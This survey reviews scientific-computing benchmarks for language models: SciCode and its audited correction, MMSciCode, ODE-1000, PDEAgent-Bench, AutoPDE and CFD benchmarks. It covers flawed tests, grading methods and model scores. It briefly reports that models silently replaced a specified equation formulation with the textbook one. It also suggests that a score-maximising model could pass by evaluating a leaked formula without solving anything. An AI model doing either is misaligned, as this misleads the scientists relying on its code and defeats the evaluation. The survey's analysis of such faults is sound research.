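HumanEval's software could run this test without changes. Some existing benchmark tests already check properties of the answer rather than fixed values. HumanEval's test for `find_zero` accepts any x that nearly solves the equation, and DS-1000 compares the distribution of random samples. FEM-Bench does the same for engineering mechanics, for example by testing whether the matrix for a beam is symmetric.

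*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that solve physical equations, describes unit tests as suited to "discrete functional correctness" and argues that a solver needs stricter evaluation. But its own evaluation is also pass or fail. A program passes if it runs, its error is at most ten times that of a baseline program (with a minimum allowance of one part in a million), and it takes at most three times as long as the baseline.

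Those rules would catch the faulty integration program without measuring its order of convergence. If the baseline is the trapezoidal rule with 1,000 intervals, the allowed error is one part in a million. The faulty program would need 500,000 intervals to meet that limit, which would take far too long. This approach accepts any good method, whereas a test that required second-order convergence would reject Simpson's rule, which is fourth order and more accurate. But the approach depends on a good baseline and on test problems that expose the fault.

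Finding suitable exact solutions is often the hard part of writing such tests, so testers commonly invent one, called a manufactured solution. The tester picks a formula for u, substitutes it into the equation and adds whatever is left over as a source term. The program then solves the modified equation, and its answer should match the formula. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) used this technique to check its solvers, and notes that it detects sign errors and mistakes in the differences between neighbouring points that comparing a program with its own finer runs cannot. The faulty shock program would still pass a test that used a smooth manufactured solution.

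Language models can do some of this work. A review, *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), describes an engineering agent that writes manufactured solutions, runs its solver on finer and finer grids and measures the errors. *PDE-SHARP* (2025) reports both the accuracy and the observed order of convergence of solvers that language models wrote.

No single check is enough for a complicated solver. For example, many programs that simulate flowing water compute the pressure at each step and use it to correct the velocity, so that no water appears or vanishes anywhere. *Re4* (2025), a study of how an agent repairs its own scientific programs, notes that an accurate pressure does not guarantee a correct velocity. A benchmark author has to decide which properties matter for each task, test them on inputs where a plausible mistake would show, and tell the model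 what accuracy it must reach.

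## Research problems in SciCode, before and after correction

SciCode is a set of 80 programming problems that scientists drew from their own research. When it appeared in 2024, models did so badly that the results seemed strong evidence that they could not do scientific computing. In August 2026 a group of researchers, most of them physicists, published a corrected version. On average, twelve leading models solved about 20% of the original problems and about 80% of the corrected ones.

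### Problems from scientists' own scripts

Most of the problems began as scripts that scientists wrote for everyday use and seldom published. Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024) chose such scripts for *SciCode* because models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The problems cover 16 fields, including optics, ecology and quantum chemistry, and a few reproduce methods from Nobel Prize-winning work.

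Each problem is divided into steps, and at each step the model writes one Python function, which can call the functions from earlier steps. The median problem has three steps and the longest has 15. Fifteen of the 80 problems are for development. Models are scored on the other 65, which have 288 steps in total. A model solves a problem only if its functions pass the tests at every step.

A model can attempt SciCode with or without background text, in which a scientist explains the theory behind a step and usually gives the formulas. It can build on its own earlier functions or on those of the reference solution. Tian and colleagues treat the hardest combination, no background and the model's own functions, as standard because it is closest to how a scientist would use a model.

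At least two scientists from the same field checked each problem, and one from another field checked that the text contained everything needed to solve it, such as physical constants. GPT-4 then attempted the problems, and the scientists studied its mistakes, clarified ambiguous text and tightened tests that let wrong programs pass. This round was probably worse at exposing tests that reject correct programs, because GPT-4 failed most of the steps anyway.

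### One problem: a map of the Haldane model

Tian and colleagues print one problem in full, about the physicist Duncan Haldane's model of electrons hopping between the points of a honeycomb lattice. A whole number, the Chern number, distinguishes the model's possible states, and if it is not zero, the material conducts electricity along its edges. The task is to compute a table of Chern numbers for N values of each of two parameters. One is a phase φ, which affects hops between second neighbours. The other is the ratio m/t₂, where m is an electron's energy at a lattice point and t₂ is the strength of those hops.

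In the first step, the model writes a function that takes an electron's momentum and returns a 2 × 2 matrix, whose eigenvalues are the energies the electron can have. The background lists the vectors between neighbouring lattice points and gives every term of the matrix. Without the background, the model has to recall or derive the formula, including the signs.

The function in the second step computes one Chern number. It covers the rectangle of possible momenta with a grid of spacing δ and finds an eigenvector of the matrix at each grid point. For each pair of neighbouring points, it takes the inner product of the two eigenvectors and scales it to size 1, which gives a complex number U. It then goes around each grid cell and computes

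F = ln(U₁ U₂ U₃⁻¹ U₄⁻¹)

where U₁ to U₄ belong to the bottom, right, top and left sides of the cell. The Chern number is the sum of F over all cells, divided by 2πi.

An eigenvector multiplied by any complex number of size 1 is still an eigenvector, and library routines choose that number arbitrarily at each grid point. A program that estimated derivatives by subtracting neighbouring eigenvectors would pick up the arbitrary jumps between them. This method avoids the problem by taking a product around each closed cell, where the arbitrary numbers cancel because each corner's number enters twice with opposite effects.

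In the third step, the model writes a function that calls the function from the second step for every pair of parameters. The example tests use N = 40, so it computes 1,600 Chern numbers. Some tests compare the results with known physics. For m = 0, the Chern number should be 1 when φ is positive and −1 when it is negative, and the whole table should stay the same when the strength of the hops between nearest neighbours changes.

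### Scores from 2024 to mid-2026

The best model in 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under the standard conditions it passed 26.0% of the steps and solved 4.6% of the problems (3 out of 65). With the background it passed 35.4% of the steps and solved 12.3% of the problems. GPT-4o solved one problem without the background and six with it.

Later scores look much higher partly because Artificial Analysis, whose results Epoch AI republishes, counts the share of steps passed and not the share of whole problems solved. On this measure, the strongest models of July 2026 all scored close to 60%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56%, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, took this as a sign that something was wrong with the benchmark. Artificial Analysis had given SciCode a weight of 8% in its main index of model ability, but the version now described in its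 *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* leaves it out.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, looked for earlier SciCode results for twelve model configurations and found that nine had been run only as plain language models, without tools. Without a way to run its code, a model cannot refine a grid or check a conserved quantity.

### What one flawed test costs

Suppose a problem has five steps, and at each one the tests reject a correct program 15% of the time. A model that never makes a mistake would then get credit for 0.85⁵, or about 44%, of such problems. With 15 steps, it would get credit for about 9%.

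Most real faults are systematic. A test with a wrong expected value rejects a correct program on every attempt, so every model fails the same problems. If 15% of all steps had such a fault, about 56% of five-step problems would be unsolvable for every model. The best models' scores would cluster below 44%, however much the models improved.

### How the audit worked

Hu and colleagues reviewed the 65 test problems one at a time. An expert in the field worked out the expected answers again, ran the reference solution against its own tests, and corrected each fault. A second expert then had to reproduce the fault and try to refute the correction. The researchers redid the corrections that failed this check. In a problem on Maxwell's equations, correcting one symmetry led them to redesign the tests for six later steps.

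They counted 263 defects. One was an entire problem, on focusing a laser beam, that had no unique answer, so they dropped it, leaving 64 problems with 287 scored steps. Of the other 262 defects, they judged that 192 caused the benchmark to reject correct programs, 8 made tests too lenient, and 62 did neither. Those 192 defects affected 155 steps and 58 of the 64 problems.

According to Hu and colleagues, 150 of the 192 faults (78%) are visible only to someone who knows the physics or mathematics. The engineers who audited SWE-bench could often find a fault by comparing a test with the task description, but in SciCode the two can agree and both be wrong.

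| Type of defect | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The text leaves a choice open | 77 | Whether to number the parts of a quantum system from 0 or 1 |
| Wrong formula, label or reference answer | 33 | A formula for the wrong kind of stock option |
| Grading depends on one particular run | 22 | The exact sequence of energies in a random simulation |
| Test inputs that are unsuitable | 14 | A starting value of zero, which hides the term under test |
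| Tolerance too tight | 13 | Agreement to 15 digits |
| Text contradicts the reference solution | 9 | A filter that includes a boundary it should exclude |
| No standard method gives the expected answer | 9 | The field of a laser beam behind a lens |
| Errors that need no scientific knowledge to spot | 85 | The charge of the electron without its leading digits |

### Choices the text left open

One problem is to write a QR factorisation using Householder's method. The program must split a matrix into a product of Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and R, which has only zeros below its diagonal. For each column in turn, the method applies a reflection that turns the entries below the diagonal into zeros.

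A QR factorization by reflections can stop before the last column of a square matrix, because that column has nothing below the diagonal. Applying a final reflection anyway only reverses the signs of Q's last column and R's last diagonal entry, so their product stays the same. The reference solution applied the final reflection and had −1.498 as R's last diagonal entry. A program that stopped earlier had +1.498 and failed.

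The Haldane problem had two such gaps. The 2 × 2 matrix has two eigenvectors at each momentum, one for each energy band, and the two bands have opposite Chern numbers. The text did not specify a band, so a program that used the upper band got every sign wrong. The text also did not specify which parameter belonged in the rows of the final table and which in the columns.

An auditor can repair such a fault by stating the convention in the text or by changing the test to accept every valid answer. Hu and colleagues stated the convention for Householder's method and changed the test for a problem on separating mixed signals. One step of that problem is to transform the data so that the signals are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Many transformations do this, but the original test accepted only one. The new test checks that the result has the required properties and spans the same space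 as the original data.

Stating the convention is fair to the model, but it tells the model something it would otherwise have to decide. In one problem, a program finds the allowed energies of a harmonic oscillator by trying values on a grid. The lowest energy is exactly 1, but the reference answer is 1.0289 because the reference solution records the first grid value past the true one and does not refine it. A program that found 1.0 failed. Hu and colleagues class this as an unstated convention, not a wrong answer. Once the problem text states the rule, a program passes by returning an energy almost 3% too high.

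A problem on heat flow through two materials has the same difficulty. The text specified central differences and the longest stable time step, and the reference solution used a simple scheme like the one for the heated rod. At the boundary between the materials, the solution used a form described in the audit log as non-conservative, which in general lets heat appear or vanish there. A program that conserved heat would get different numbers and fail, even with the form stated in the text.

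### Wrong answers, fixed random numbers and tight tolerances

Some formulas were wrong. One problem is to price a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price K. The text gave its value on the final day as max(K − s, 0), where s is the share price, but this is the value of a put option, the right to sell. In a problem on light beams, a formula for rotating a set of waves contained −2 instead of +2, so the rotation did not preserve lengths as it should. The expected answers came from the wrong formula, so correct programs failed.

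In a problem on Burgers' equation, the original test inputs would fail a program that followed the problem's text. The starting speed jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0, and the program must compute the average speed over each cell from three sample points. The original tests used odd numbers of cells, which put the middle sample of the middle cell exactly on the jump. The text assigned x = 0 to the left side of the jump, which gives an average of −4/9 for that cell, but the expected answer assigned it to the right, which gives 4/9. The true average is zero, so a program that integrated more accurately would also have failed. Hu and colleagues switched to even numbers of cells, which put the jump on a cell boundary.

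Another 22 defects made grading depend on matching one particular run. In one problem, a program estimates the energy of a helium atom by moving sample points at random. The original tests fixed the random seed and compared the whole sequence of energies with the reference solution's. A correct program that draws its random numbers in a different order gets a different sequence, so it could fail. The corrected test requires the average energy to be within 0.05 of the known value, −2.9037 in atomic units.

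This class includes some programs that use no random numbers. The tests for the Maxwell problem required the output of one particular time-stepping scheme, and other valid schemes differed from it by about 1%, far more than the tolerance. The new test compares the program's output with a highly accurate solution and sets the tolerance according to the error expected of a second-order method.

The strictest tolerance was one part in 10¹⁵, for a calculation with a 101 × 101 matrix. Ordinary rounding at that size causes errors of about one part in 10¹³, so Hu and colleagues relaxed the limit to one part in 10⁸. Another test, on molecular motion, compared entire trajectories after 20,000 and 40,000 time steps. The motion is chaotic, so a difference in the last digit grows exponentially and two correct programs produce different trajectories. The corrected test stops after 500 and 1,000 steps.

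The original comparison for the Haldane problem was also too strict. The tests used a grid spacing of δ = 2π/30, which makes the rectangle of momenta about 17.3 cells wide, so a program has to stop short of the edge, overshoot it or adjust the spacing. This choice can change the result near the borders between regions with different Chern numbers, but the original test required every entry in the table to match.

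Some corrections made the tests harder to pass. In a problem on the hydrogen atom, all three tests of one function set the wave function to zero. This removes the term containing the physics, so code that ignored the term passed. Linge and Langtangen warn against such special values. A test of the energy between two graphene layers had a misplaced bracket, `np.abs(energy - energy_ref < 2)`, so it accepted any energy below the reference value.

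### Scores on the corrected problems

Hu and colleagues ran twelve models from 2026 on both versions, giving them the background and one attempt per step. After correction, the share of steps passed rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, and the share of whole problems solved rose from 9–27% to 69–92%. The table gives percentages for eight of the models.

| Model | Steps, original | Problems, original | Steps, corrected | Problems, corrected | Problems, corrected, no background |
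|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2 | 23.4 | 98.3 | 92.2 | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7 | 20.3 | 95.1 | 90.6 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5 | 17.2 | 97.2 | 87.5 | 51.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2 | 23.4 | 89.5 | 81.2 | not reported |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9 | 26.6 | 89.9 | 79.7 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0 | 25.0 | 92.3 | 78.1 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 50.2 | 17.2 | 90.2 | 78.1 | 46.4 |
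| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3 | 9.4 | 83.7 | 68.8 | 40.6 |

The ranking also changed, with Seed 2.1 Pro solving the most problems on the original benchmark but coming sixth on the corrected one. Most of these figures come from a single run, and one problem is worth 1.6 points, so small differences between models mean little.

The models could have gained because the tests became fairer or because the new text gave them more information. To separate these effects, Hu and colleagues used the corrected tests to regrade the programs that six of the models had written for the original problems. The share of problems solved rose from 9–25% to 30–39%. The programs had not changed, so this gain came from the tests. For the four models with a full comparison, the corrected tests account for 20–35% of the improvement in steps solved.

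The rest came from new programs written in response to the corrected text. Much of it must be legitimate, since a program that had guessed the other sign for Householder's method would fail the corrected test too. But some of the added text also helps solve the problems. For example, the original text of a problem on pattern formation described the numerical scheme only in words, while matching the reference answer required particular update formulas. Hu and colleagues write that their corrections do not make the problems scientifically easier, but they did not measure this. They also did not run the extra experiments that would separate the effect of clearer text from the luck of a new attempt.

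They also found faults caused by software versions. Five expected values changed when they ran the same reference code with current libraries. Every step of one problem failed in an older environment because the problem's setup code imported a plotting library that was not installed there. The researchers therefore graded each program with both old and new libraries and accepted it if it passed with either.

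### Without the background text

Hu and colleagues also ran five models on the corrected problems without the background. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 still passed 80–83% of the steps, but they solved only 52–66% of the problems, compared with 78–91% when given the background. The researchers then examined 31 steps that at least two of these three models passed only with the background.

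Some failures came from long derivations. In one problem, laser beams hold tiny particles in a row, and the particles affect one another through scattered light. Each of the three models derived a different matrix for the system. Claude Opus 4.8 left out the stiffness of the laser traps, GPT-5.5 left out a shift in the particles' frequencies, and Gemini 3.5 Flash counted the stiffness twice.

Other errors came from a missing fact or a slip. Light that a material scatters straight back reverses direction, so its momentum changes by 2k, but the models used k. In a problem on controlling the temperature of a molecular simulation, they chose the right method but made mistakes such as halving a half-step twice.

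In the finite element problem, by contrast, the text contained the information the models needed. Finite element programs start from a weak form, which requires the equation to hold only on average over small elements. Here the equation describes a substance that a flow carries much faster than it spreads by itself. Standard finite elements produce false oscillations in such cases, and a common remedy, called SUPG, adds terms that act along the flow. The text specified a non-standard weak form, but all three models replaced it with the textbook version, with no mention of the change. They used the stated form only when the background repeated the equations.

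Silently changing the equations is a serious fault in a research assistant, since a scientist may have a good reason for an unusual formulation. But the example is better evidence about following instructions than about numerical skill. The problem also had eight defects before the audit. In one, the text gave a formula that depended on the element size, while the reference solution used a fixed value of 200.

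Some of the drop without the background may come from false failures. The audit log lists several corrections to the background text, including the note on the last Householder reflection, the normalisation of the functions in the light-beam problem and the base of a logarithm in a genetics problem. A model that does not see the background can still fail these tests for choosing a different convention. Hu and colleagues do not estimate how often this happened.

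### How much of the gap was real

The low scores of 2026 came mostly from flaws in the benchmark. Under fair tests, the same unchanged programs solved more problems, in some cases at least twice as many, and models given the background and clear conventions solved most of the problems. SciCode no longer supports the claim that leading models cannot write research code to a detailed specification.

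The 2024 scores also reflected a real weakness. Hu and colleagues found no score-lowering defect in 132 of the 287 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed about 75 steps without the background, so even if all of those were among the 132, it failed more than 40% of the 132. A flawed earlier step may explain some of these failures, but probably not most.

The count of 192 defects that reject correct programs is too high. If all 155 affected steps had been impossible, no model could have passed more than 132 steps of the original benchmark, but Kimi K3 passed 173. Some of the labels are doubtful. One of the 192 is a test of light absorption that was too lenient, because its expected values were so close to zero that a function returning 0 passed. Another is a formula for the mass of a star with r³ instead of r², but according to the log the reference solution had the right exponent, so a program with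 the correct physics would have passed. Such cases affect the count but not the re-graded scores.

The same team chose and checked the corrections and ran the models. The second expert on each problem confirmed faults that the first had found and did not search independently, so there is no measure of how often two experts would agree. The team found 109 of the 262 defects in expert review. It found the other 153 by comparing the original files with the corrected ones, and experts then confirmed them. The full log is public, so other scientists can check each change.

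The corrected benchmark also tests fewer of the decisions a numerical programmer has to make. Where the problem text now specifies the scheme, grid or stopping rule, a model only has to implement it. The audit's best repairs, such as the new Maxwell test, leave the choice of method to the model and check the accuracy of the result.

### Functions from published papers in MMSciCode

*MMSciCode* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark built from 285 research papers with public code. Of its 624 problems, 488 are in Python, 92 in R and 44 in C or C++. Biology supplies 290 of them and computer science 167. For each problem, an expert removed one important function from a paper's code. The model writes the function again, using the surrounding code and the relevant parts of the paper. The software then puts the model's version into the project and runs an average of 7.2 tests.

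GPT-5.4 solved 59.9% of the problems, the best result for a model without tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 55.6% without tools and 88.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The smaller Haiku 4.6 solved 82.7% in Claude Code. Six specialists who attempted 30 of the problems solved 60.0% from memory, 86.7% with books and the internet, and 93.3% after seeing the reference solutions. Their score with books and the internet was slightly below Sonnet's in Claude Code and slightly above Haiku's.

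The C and C++ results look suspicious. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and many far weaker models all solved 5 out of 44 (11.4%). No model without tools solved more than 6, while Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 solved 35. A shared obstacle, such as missing information about how the project compiles, would explain this better than a lack of scientific knowledge. As in DSCodeBench, the tests treat the original code as correct, so a mistake in it could become the expected answer.

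## Benchmarks that ask for a whole solver

Many SciCode problems specify the scheme, grid or stopping rule. Several benchmarks published since 2025 give only an equation or a physical situation and leave most of these decisions to the model. The model's solver can then fail in the same ways as the three faulty programs, for example by using an unstable time step. The grading has to separate good solvers from bad ones without prescribing a method.

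### Stiff equations

An ordinary differential equation describes how a quantity changes with one variable, usually time. A program solves it by stepping forward, and the programmer chooses how to compute each new value. An explicit method, like the simple scheme for the heated rod, uses only values that are already known. An implicit method has to solve an equation for the new value, which takes more computation per step.

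The choice matters for an equation such as

y′ = −1000 (y − cos t)

If y starts at 2, it falls almost exactly to cos t within a hundredth of a second and then follows that curve, which changes over seconds. Steps of 0.1 seconds would be short enough to draw the curve, but Euler's method, the simplest explicit method, multiplies any deviation from it by 1 − 1000Δt at each step. That factor is −99 for a step of 0.1 seconds, and the method is stable only with steps shorter than 0.002 seconds. An equation is stiff if stability forces an explicit method to take much shorter steps than the shape of the solution requires. The implicit version of Euler's method divides the deviation by 1 + 1000Δt at each step, so it is stable for any step size.

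With a step of 0.1, the explicit method's output blows up, and anyone would notice. The error is harder to notice with a step of exactly 0.002. The factor is then −1, so the computed value keeps alternating between one unit above the curve and one unit below it. If the program saves only every tenth value, a common way to keep files small, it saves only values above the curve. The output is a smooth cosine that is 1 too high everywhere, with no error message.

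SciPy's solvers guard against this by adjusting their step size as they go. On this equation, SciPy's default explicit solver would return a good curve but need roughly 3,000 steps to cover ten seconds, while an implicit solver would need far fewer. With such a library, choosing the wrong solver usually makes the computation slower rather than less accurate.

### A thousand problems in words

Gaonkar and colleagues built ODE-1000, a set of 1,000 problems described in plain language. In one, a capacitor starts at 10 volts and discharges through a resistor with a time constant of 2 seconds, and the model must find the voltage at 200 points over 10 seconds. It has to derive V′ = −V/2 and then call SciPy's `solve_ivp` with a suitable method.

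GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions, the equations and the reference programs. The researchers ran each program, solved the equation exactly with SymPy, and discarded the problem if the relative error between the two answers was above 1%. They grade the models' programs against the exact answer with the same limit. The relative error is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two curves, divided by the square root of the sum of the exact curve's squared values.

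This filter compares GPT-4.1's program with GPT-4.1's equation, so it cannot detect when the equation doesn't match the description. If both leave out a term, the problem stays in the benchmark, and a model that solves the problem as described fails. The filter also removes every problem whose solution has no formula, which excludes most nonlinear equations. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 for problems on which the wrong kind of solver gives large errors or becomes unstable, but the filter does not check that the problems have this property. Since running time doesn't affect the score, a model that always used an explicit solver might lose few points.

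Gaonkar and colleagues tested models on 100 of the problems. They report accuracy only among programs that ran, so the share of problems solved is that accuracy multiplied by the share of programs that ran. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, wrote programs that ran on 27 problems, and 63% of those were accurate, so it solved 17 of the 100. After training on the other 900 problems, it solved 85. Llama3-8B went from 86 to 93 with the same training. Newer models that reason before answering, such as Qwen3-8B, came close to 100% with only an example in the prompt. By late 2025, even fairly small models could solve simple problems of this kind.

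### Equations that only look stiff

Gaonkar and colleagues also wrote equations with huge coefficients that cancel. One is

y′ = 50000 (cos 2t − 2cos² t + 1) y + sin 2t

Because cos 2t equals 2cos² t − 1, the bracket is zero and the equation reduces to y′ = sin 2t, which is not stiff. The model has to choose between an explicit and an implicit solver, and the correct choice is always explicit.

GPT-4.1 classified the equation as stiff because of the 50,000 and chose an implicit solver. On another equation, it checked by evaluating a polynomial that is zero everywhere, but made an arithmetic error and got 625. With a plain prompt, it chose correctly on 21.7% of the equations with trigonometric identities, 76.4% of those with inverse functions such as arcsin(sin t), and 92.6% of those with polynomials. A longer prompt that told it to simplify first raised all three scores to 100%. Qwen3-8B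 in reasoning mode scored 100% with either prompt.

These scores measure numerical judgement less well than they seem to. The set contains no truly stiff equations, so a model that always answered "explicit" would score 100%. The mistake is also harmless here, because an implicit solver gives the right answer to a non-stiff equation, only with more work per step. Even a program that left the bracket unsimplified would work, because rounding makes the bracket about 10⁻¹⁶ instead of zero, and 50,000 times that is still negligible.

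### Run, then be accurate, then be fast

PDEAgent-Bench has 645 problems from 11 families of partial differential equations, which involve more than one variable, usually position and time. The families include heat flow, waves, the bending of solids and slow viscous flow. The regions on which the equations are solved range in shape from a square to a gear and a dumbbell. The model receives the equation, the region, the conditions at its edges and a grid of output points. It must write a program with a finite element library, which divides the region into small pieces and approximates the solution on each. All 645 problems are available for the Python library DOLFINx, 510 for Firedrake, also in Python, and 313 for deal.II, which uses C++.

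The model chooses the mesh, the type of element, the time step and the method for solving the resulting system of equations. The grading software then checks in turn whether the program runs, whether it is accurate enough and whether it is fast enough. A baseline program sets the limits for accuracy and speed.

Two programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, one on accuracy and the other on running time. In the first problem, a flow carries a diffusing substance. The program's error was 0.099%, just over the limit of 0.090%, although it used only 2 of the 31 seconds allowed. In the second, on a stretched quarter-disc, the error was 35 times smaller than the limit, but the program took 7.5 seconds instead of the permitted 4.8. A finer mesh in the first problem and a coarser one in the second would probably have passed both. The prompt does not state the limits, so the model had to choose an accuracy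 without a target.

In the May 2026 results of *PDEAgent-Bench*, models had one attempt per problem and could not run their code. On DOLFINx, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 54.1% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.7 47.8%, GPT-5.4 46.0% and DeepSeek V3.2 4.2%. Most failures happened at the first check, often because the program crashed. For stronger models, the other two checks mattered more, and which one depended on the library:

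- With deal.II, 67.4% of Gemini's programs ran and were accurate, but only 32.3% were also fast enough. For Opus 4.7 the figures were 52.4% and 28.1%.
- With Firedrake, 40.2% of Gemini's programs ran but were not accurate enough, and 32.4% passed.

Slow viscous flow (the Stokes equations) was among the hardest problem families. The program computes velocity and pressure together, and many natural choices of element types for the two make the computed pressure oscillate. If the problem fixes the velocity along the whole boundary, the equations determine the pressure only up to a constant, so the program must also set that constant. GPT-5.4 passed 34.4% of these problems on DOLFINx, and most other systems passed under 25%.

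To test how much of the difficulty came from the libraries, the researchers gave Gemini a working program skeleton with only the numerical parts left blank. Its pass rate rose by just two to four points on each library, so remembering how a library works was a small part of the difficulty.

The benchmark builds 536 of its 645 problems from manufactured solutions, whose formulas it hides from the model. But in all four worked examples in the paper, the prompt includes the same formula as the one for the values at the edge of the region. A program could evaluate it at every output point and pass all three checks without solving anything. The four programs that the paper describes did real finite element calculations, but a model trained to maximise its score might well learn the shortcut.

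### Letting the model debug and refine

*CodePDE* (Li, Marwah and colleagues, 2025) is a framework that lets a language model write, run and revise a solver, as a person would. The model reasons about the equation, writes a program and, if it crashes, uses the error message to repair the code. It can then revise a working program to make it more accurate, or write many programs so that the best can be kept. Gaonkar and colleagues report that the resulting solvers were in some cases better than both those written by human experts and neural networks trained to predict the solution directly.

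Later tests separate the effect of the CodePDE framework from the effect of running the code. *PDEAgent-Bench* tested CodePDE with GPT-5.4 but blocked repairs based on running the program. CodePDE passed 44.7% of the DOLFINx problems, slightly fewer than GPT-5.4 alone. When GPT-5.4 had three attempts per problem, with feedback after each failure, its pass rate rose from 46.0% to 59.8% with DOLFINx, from 38.0% to 43.7% with Firedrake, and from 19.2% to 26.8% with deal.II. The gains came mostly from repairing crashes and misused library functions. Feedback helped much less on Stokes problems and on problems dominated by strong flow.

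The feedback can also include the size of the program's error, which the grading software measures against the reference answer. An engineer with a new problem has no reference answer and would have to estimate the error by refining the grid. The test therefore shows how well a model uses error feedback, but not whether it can estimate the error itself.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPDE*, argue that when a solver fails, agents usually edit its code, although the fault may be in the numerical method. In their example, a flow carries a slotted disc once around a circle, so the disc should end where it started. A first-order upwind scheme on a 96 × 96 grid had a relative error of 1.19, which means that the total error was larger than the disc. The same scheme on a 256 × 256 grid took 18 times as long and still had an error of 0.95. A fifth-order method had an error of 0.46 on the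 96 × 96 grid.

Their agent, AutoPDE, writes down its diagnosis of the equation and its choice of method before it writes any code. It then adjusts the grid and the solver using trial runs that take little compute. Dong and colleagues compared it with CodePDE and two general coding agents on a 191-problem version of PDEAgent-Bench. They left out the 50 problems on the Poisson equation, a standard equation for steady states, as too easy because Claude Opus 4.6 solved them all in a single attempt. The table gives the percentage of programs that ran and the percentage that passed all three checks.

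| System | Ran, Opus 4.6 | Passed, Opus 4.6 | Ran, GPT 5.1 | Passed, GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, one attempt | 30.9 | 25.1 | 29.8 | 21.5 |
| mini-swe-agent | 26.7 | 22.0 | 61.8 | 38.2 |
| OpenHands | 29.3 | 25.7 | 48.2 | 40.3 |
| CodePDE | 41.4 | 31.9 | 15.2 | 11.0 |
| AutoPDE | 62.3 | 54.5 | 64.4 | 54.5 |

CodePDE was the best of the older agents with Opus 4.6 but the worst with GPT 5.1, where it did worse than a single attempt by GPT 5.1 alone. A framework's score with one model therefore does not reliably predict its score with another.

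AutoPDE's lead depends heavily on written guides to ten families of equations, including all eight in the test. It passed 48.6% of a set of 107 problems with the guides, and 14.0% when both the guides and the step that uses them to choose a method were removed. Removing only the trial runs hardly changed the share of programs that ran, but it cut the pass rate to 37.4%. Repairing code can get a program to run, but measuring its error and running time helps it pass the later checks. The agents in this comparison also had more help than the models in the original benchmark, because their prompts stated the limits and gave the exact solution for problems with a manufactured solution.

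Dong and colleagues examined problems where a flow carries a substance much faster than the substance spreads. All the agents nearly always used the textbook remedy, SUPG stabilisation, when the flow was strong. With Opus 4.6, two of the three older agents still passed none of these problems. Dong and colleagues' explanation is that the stabilisation strength depends on the mesh width and the element degree, so an agent that picks the three separately can get an inconsistent combination.

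Their data suggest a simpler cause. An inconsistent combination should give a program that runs but returns a poor answer. With Opus 4.6, however, none of the programs by mini-swe-agent and OpenHands ran to completion on these problems, and every program by CodePDE and AutoPDE that did run also passed. Most of the failures were therefore probably crashes or timeouts. The GPT 5.1 results fit the inconsistency explanation better, because 66.7% of mini-swe-agent's programs ran but only 38.1% passed.

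### Fluid dynamics in three parts

*CFDLLMBench*, by Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues (2026), tests computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of flowing liquids and gases. Its three parts separate knowing the subject from being able to do the work:

- CFDQuery has 90 multiple-choice questions at graduate level on fluid mechanics, linear algebra and numerical methods.
- CFDCodeBench has 24 problems, each of which states an equation, its boundary and starting conditions and the quantity to compute. The model writes a Python solver, which takes 70 lines on average.
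- FoamBench has 126 simulations for OpenFOAM, a widely used open-source program. The model writes the input files, usually six or seven files with 300 to 600 lines in total.

FoamBench has 110 cases that are variations on 11 OpenFOAM tutorials and 16 that experts designed from scratch. In one of the 16, fluid flows past two square obstacles, and the language model must turn a description of their size and position into a working mesh. In the harder cases, it must also choose a turbulence model, which approximates the effect of swirls too small for the mesh to capture.

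Models did fairly well on the questions and badly on the rest. The best solved 14% of the coding problems, or three or four out of 24, and 34% of the FoamBench cases. The models that reached 34% used Foam-Agent, an agent framework that looks up similar cases and reviews errors. Without a framework, the models solved almost none. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of the 16 new cases even with a framework. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to how current ones would do.

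The coding problems are unusual because grading includes a refinement test. The grading software reruns each program with a finer grid and shorter time steps, and the error must shrink. The accuracy limit is very loose. A program gets full marks for accuracy if its normalised squared error (the sum of the squared differences divided by the sum of the squared reference values) is at most 10%, which is a relative error of about 32% after taking the square root.

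The faulty shock program shows why the refinement test is needed. At time 0.2 the true shock has moved 0.1 to the right, so the region where u = 1 is 1.1 long, but the program still gives a length of 1. The normalised squared error is 0.1/1.1, or 9%, which is within the limit, but it stays at 9% on every grid, so the program fails the refinement test. The faulty integration program would pass that test because its error shrinks, though at the wrong rate.

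The refinement test can also reject a good program. The reference answer is sometimes a formula and sometimes the output of an expert's program, and some of the problems come from teaching materials. If a reference program used a coarse grid, refining an accurate solver would bring it closer to the true solution but possibly further from the reference, and the test would count that as a growing error. This may explain some of the failures.

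### Correct and fast on a graphics processor

Large simulations often run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once. *GPUPhysBench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) sets 50 tasks on fluids, deformable solids and granular materials such as sand. An agent writes the program in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. The agent has 30 minutes for a single operation or 60 minutes for a complete simulator, and it can compile and run its code on the GPU used for grading.

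This benchmark leaves the agent less choice than the others. The prompt fixes the equations, the discretisation and the boundary conditions, and the agent decides how to carry out the calculation quickly. The score is the program's speed relative to a program that human experts optimised.

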